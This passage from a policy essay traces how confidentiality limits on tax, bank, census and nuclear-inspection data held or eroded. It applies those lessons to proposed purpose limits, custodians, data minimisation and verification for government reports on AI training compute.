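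In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the agreement, because Judge Edwards found that the exception plainly covers addresses if the request is valid. In September another panel of the same court held that the data exchange probably broke the law. ICE did not have to supply real addresses, and the procedure did not restrict the answers to people working on the individual cases. The panel upheld an order against the IRS that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had issued in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025). The government complained that this would hinder investigations, and the panel replied that "that's a gripe with Congress, not the court", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

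Two procedural requirements, an address for each person and an investigator for each case, stopped the transfer. The purpose written into the exception did not, because Congress had allowed use in criminal investigations and staying after a removal order can be a crime. The two requirements make it very hard to ask about a million people at once, and a judge can check them without guessing at anyone's motives.

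However, the courts acted only after the IRS had given ICE the addresses. In February 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ordered ICE not to look at or use them. The government appealed, and at the October hearing the appeals judges repeatedly suggested that its argument could expose nearly anyone's tax returns (Manganis 2026, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

ICE's investigators could also find some of these addresses by searching bank reports themselves, since the reports include the customer's address. The Treasury oversees both systems, but different statutes give them different protections.

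### Census answers

Census law has a simpler rule. Officials may use the answers only for statistics, and only sworn staff may see an individual form. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) traces the wording to a 1909 law that protected businesses but not households. For households, President Taft proclaimed that the 1910 census had nothing to do with taxes, the army or law enforcement, and that answering could harm no one. During the First World War, officials used the answers to find and prosecute people who had not registered for the draft, arguing that the proclamation did not have the force of law.

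Congress extended the legal protection to individuals' census answers in 1929 and suspended it in 1942. The FBI had proposed opening census answers to intelligence agencies in 1939, but President Roosevelt shelved the idea after the Census Bureau and the Commerce Department objected. In early 1941 his administration forced the bureau's director to retire, and that May the new director, J. C. Capt, proposed opening the records. A House committee held up the proposal until the United States entered the war. Congress then added it to the Second War Powers Act of March 1942. Any agency head could now ask in writing for the Commerce Department's records "for use in connection with the conduct of the war".

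Agencies made at least 31 requests for business data in about three months. In August 1943 the Secret Service asked for a list of Japanese Americans in Washington to help it investigate threats to the president, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). By then, the government was holding most of the West Coast's Japanese Americans in camps. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reported that census officials released the names within seven days. The release was legal because Congress had lifted the limit on sharing census data. That suspension expired in 1947. For decades, census officials generally denied releasing information on individuals.

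The Federal Reports Act of 1942, which was meant to reduce paperwork, led to another breach. It let an agency pass on confidential answers if the receiving agency could itself demand the same information under threat of criminal penalties. The Justice Department argued that its antitrust lawyers qualified because they could get subpoenas, and in 1958 the Bureau of Mines had to show them company records that it had collected in confidence. In 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that confidentiality did not cover copies of census forms that a paper company had kept in its own files. Congress restored the protection in 1962.

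Census confidentiality then survived the USA PATRIOT Act. One section let the FBI seek court orders for "any tangible things" in terrorism and intelligence investigations, and the Justice Department's National Security Division thought this might include census forms. The department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed in *Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act* (2010), reasoning that broad wording in a later law should not override a specific promise of confidentiality unless Congress makes that intention clear. The same Act expressly opened confidential education records, so Congress knew how to make such an exception. But a later administration can abandon such an opinion. Talking Points Memo's *Newly Released DOJ Email Prompts Questions About Census Confidentiality* described how Justice Department officials under President Trump avoided confirming that they agreed with the 2010 opinion.

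The rule protects individuals but not groups. In 2004 it emerged that the Census Bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security figures on Arab Americans by zip code, according to Fordham University's announcement of the findings on Japanese Americans. *The Myth of Census Confidentiality* finds no real basis for thinking the law forbids harmful uses of such totals if they identify nobody. A similar rule for compute reports would let officials add up the chips developers plan to buy, and that total is most of the information needed for industrial policy.

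### Nuclear declarations

Countries that have given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and its inspectors check the declarations. The standard agreement, from the early 1970s, confines this work to the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nobody diverts the material to weapons. The agency must protect commercial and industrial secrets, and it may pass specific information only to its governing board and to staff who need it for their work. If a country regards a plant's design as especially sensitive, it can have inspectors study the documents on its premises instead of sending them to the agency.

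These limits keep the declarations away from tax collectors and commercial rivals, and unlike Section 6103, they have no exception for other crimes. If a country cheats, the agency can still report it to the board, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

The countries that supply the information can enforce the limits by refusing particular inspectors or ending cooperation altogether. European governments used similar leverage to limit American searches of SWIFT payment messages. An AI developer subject to American law couldn't use such leverage, but foreign governments could if an international agreement covered their data centers.

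The weak point in such limits is the people who see the information. In 1999 American newspapers reported that U.S. intelligence had used the UN commission inspecting Iraq's weapons to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A country that suspects this has good reason to admit fewer inspectors, so secretly using inspections to spy can undermine the inspections.

### The rules that would cover compute reports now

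American law already has confidentiality rules for the two main kinds of compute information. The rules in the Defense Production Act would cover surveys of AI developers like the one in January 2024. Those in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 cover information that chip sellers and data centers give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

| | Defense Production Act | Export Control Reform Act |
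|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | No disclosure of information that a company asks officials to keep confidential, or that they consider confidential themselves | No public release, even under the Freedom of Information Act |
| Who can lift it | The president or his delegate, if secrecy would harm the national defense | The Secretary of Commerce, if release is in the national interest |
| Sharing with other agencies | Needs the same finding about the national defense | Required, if the information is relevant to enforcing export controls |
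| Names a single danger | No | No |

Both laws protect a company from its competitors better than from officials who want its reports for another purpose. The export law's duty to share applies to any agency that obtains relevant information, not only BIS, so a new AI safety office would probably have to pass on signs of chip smuggling. Congress exempted census answers from this duty and left tax information under Section 6103. Congress would need to write a similar exemption to protect compute reports.

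### A clause and a custodian

A bounded purpose clause would replace "highly useful" with a particular danger, and might allow officials to use compute reports only to find or stop AI systems that act outside their developers' control. If the 1970 Act had named only tax evasion and secret foreign accounts, drug prosecutors would have had to ask Congress before using bank reports, as would the officials who asked banks to look for export control evasion in 2022. Congress would very likely have agreed to the use against drugs, so the clause would have forced a debate without preventing the change.

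The statute also has to define the danger itself. Otherwise officials could widen it, as the State Department widened "terrorism" by listing drug cartels.

A later Congress could undo such a clause with a single sentence, as Congress did in 1942 when it opened the Commerce Department's records "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Congress can't prevent this, but it can require any later exception to mention the clause by name. Judges and government lawyers would then be less likely to infer an exception from a general law.

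Who holds the reports also matters. An agency without enforcement duties gains little from helping with other agencies' cases and depends on honest answers, so it has reason to refuse requests for its reports. In the early 1900s the Secretary of Commerce and Labor ordered the Census Bureau to show manufacturers' returns to the office that investigated large corporations. The bureau's director refused, and the cabinet supported him. FinCEN, which the Treasury created to serve investigators, had no such reason to refuse local police in 1993. A statistical office might have had one, but even a refusal then would have come too late to stop the drug prosecutors of the 1980s.

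A president can weaken this safeguard without an act of Congress. Roosevelt's administration replaced the director of the census, and the IRS changed its interpretation of Section 6103 in 2025 although the text stayed the same. A fixed term for the agency's head would help, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has widened presidents' power to dismiss agency heads.

### Collecting less and keeping it for less time

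Bank reports need personal details because their purpose is to find people. Fewer fields would have made them less useful to drug agents and immigration officers, but also to the tax collectors who wanted them in 1970. A report about rogue AI can leave out much more. It could give the developer's name, the dates of the training run, the number of operations and the results of safety tests, without the chips' serial numbers or location. Export officials would then learn that a developer had a lot of compute, but not where to look for missing chips.

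The law would have to list every field a compute report could contain and forbid others. FinCEN turned an ordinary suspicious activity report into an export control report by asking banks to type a key term into it. The 2024 proposal for cloud providers left a similar opening by letting BIS ask further questions about anything that raised national security concerns. A later Congress could add fields for future reports but couldn't recover details that nobody had collected.

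Deletion dates have the same advantage. If the Treasury had deleted each bank report after two years, the report on the restaurant owner's 1997 deposit would have been gone before the 2001 law gave intelligence analysts access. Congress can extend a deletion date, but only for reports that haven't been deleted yet.

Deletion works only if other agencies have no copies. This would be hard to ensure for bank reports now, because several federal agencies have connected the data to their own systems. Deletion can also hinder investigations. If a rogue model caused damage, officials might want to know who had trained something similar three years earlier.

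### Evidence, logs and penalties

Lawmakers could forbid the government to use compute reports as evidence against the company that filed them. Developers could then describe dangerous test results more frankly. Census law has a similar rule for the statistics and copies of forms that the bureau may release. Nobody may use them to the detriment of the person they concern, except to prosecute violations of census law.

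Barring the use of bank reports as evidence would have changed little, because investigators mostly use a suspicious activity report as a lead and then subpoena the customer's records, which they can show to a jury. To have any effect, a bar would also have to cover evidence that officials found by following the report, and prosecutors would have to prove that their evidence came from another source. The bar should also protect the company's own copy of the report, as Congress learned from the paper company's case. A later Congress could lift the bar and allow the use of old reports too, unless officials had already deleted them.

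A log of every search, with the official's name and reason, could have revealed the new uses of bank reports sooner and given Congress's auditors better evidence of whether the searches did any good, though it would not have stopped any of those uses. But somebody outside the agency has to read the log. In 1942 Roosevelt ordered agencies that requested statistical data from the Commerce Department to send a copy to the Budget Bureau. Within three months a Budget Bureau official was complaining that the agencies were not doing so, and decades later Anderson and Seltzer found only patchy records.

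The court order against the IRS is a stronger model because it requires notice before a disclosure. The government can file the notice in secret to avoid alerting suspects. Presidents and legislators can quietly weaken this kind of oversight by exempting classified searches or understaffing the overseer.

Penalties for misuse work only when another limit prohibits the use. Officials who used bank reports against drugs, terrorism or smuggling were obeying the law, so no penalty could have stopped them. Tax law has clearer prohibitions, and willful unlawful disclosure is a felony. A taxpayer can also sue the government for at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, unless the official misread the law in good faith. In September 2026 the appeals court wrote that the IRS was "on notice twice over", which would make that defense harder to use again.

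The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute misuse of the reports, and it may be the department that wanted the information. People with a right to sue don't need prosecutors to act, but Congress can take that right away afterward. In 2008, Congress gave immunity to telephone companies that had helped with warrantless surveillance after September 11.

### Proving one fact about a training run

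Officials could also check a training run without receiving a report on it. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar problem from 1996 to 2002, when they wanted to verify plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing how the weapons worked. Their experts designed a detector inside a sealed enclosure that would show a green light if the plutonium matched an agreed description and a red one if it did not. The governments never put it into regular use.

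For AI, the procedure could work like this:

1. As the model trains, the developer's computers keep a log and calculate a fingerprint of it, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the log.
2. The developer sends the fingerprint to the custodian, who can't work out the log from it.
3. The custodian later asks one question, such as whether the run exceeded 10^26 operations.
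4. A program that both sides have inspected reads the log at the developer's site, confirms the fingerprint, and answers yes or no.

A fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the log, but not that the log was true to begin with. A developer could leave out half its chips, so someone would still have to compare the log with the number of chips in the building or the electricity they used. Cryptographers can produce a proof that needs no trusted program, but producing one for a large training run would take far more computation than the training itself.

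Banks already do something similar under Section 314 by searching their own accounts for a suspect's name. If cash reporting had worked this way, the Treasury would have had no database to open to local police in 1993 or to intelligence agencies in 2001. It would also have found it much harder to identify tax evaders it did not already suspect. A later Congress could require developers to hand over their logs, but it would have to overcome the developers' objections to a new demand.

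### What a strict limit would block

These limits prevent some good uses. The Federal Trade Commission complained in 1953 that the Census Bureau was withholding information the Commission had legal authority to collect itself. The Commission had to survey the same companies again or go without the information. Roosevelt's budget director had earlier called such strictness "rather unimaginative".

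Limiting reports to one purpose could do much more harm with AI. Suppose the custodian learns from a developer's safety tests that a customer is using the model to design a biological weapon. The model isn't rogue, because it is doing what its user asked. A clause that covers only rogue AI would therefore forbid the custodian from warning the police, which hardly anyone would want.

The tax code deals with this through exceptions for terrorism and emergencies. A narrower exception for compute reports could let the custodian disclose facts about a named person or model when lives are in immediate danger, with notice to an outside judge. A similar rule for bank records would have let the FBI look for the two hijackers whose names it had in August 2001, but would not have let analysts search years of old reports for patterns.

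This exception still would not cover most chip smuggling, which rarely puts anyone in immediate danger. If the custodian noticed that a developer's chips were being smuggled to China, it could not report it. Supporters of export controls would object, and Congress might not be able to pass compute reporting without their votes.
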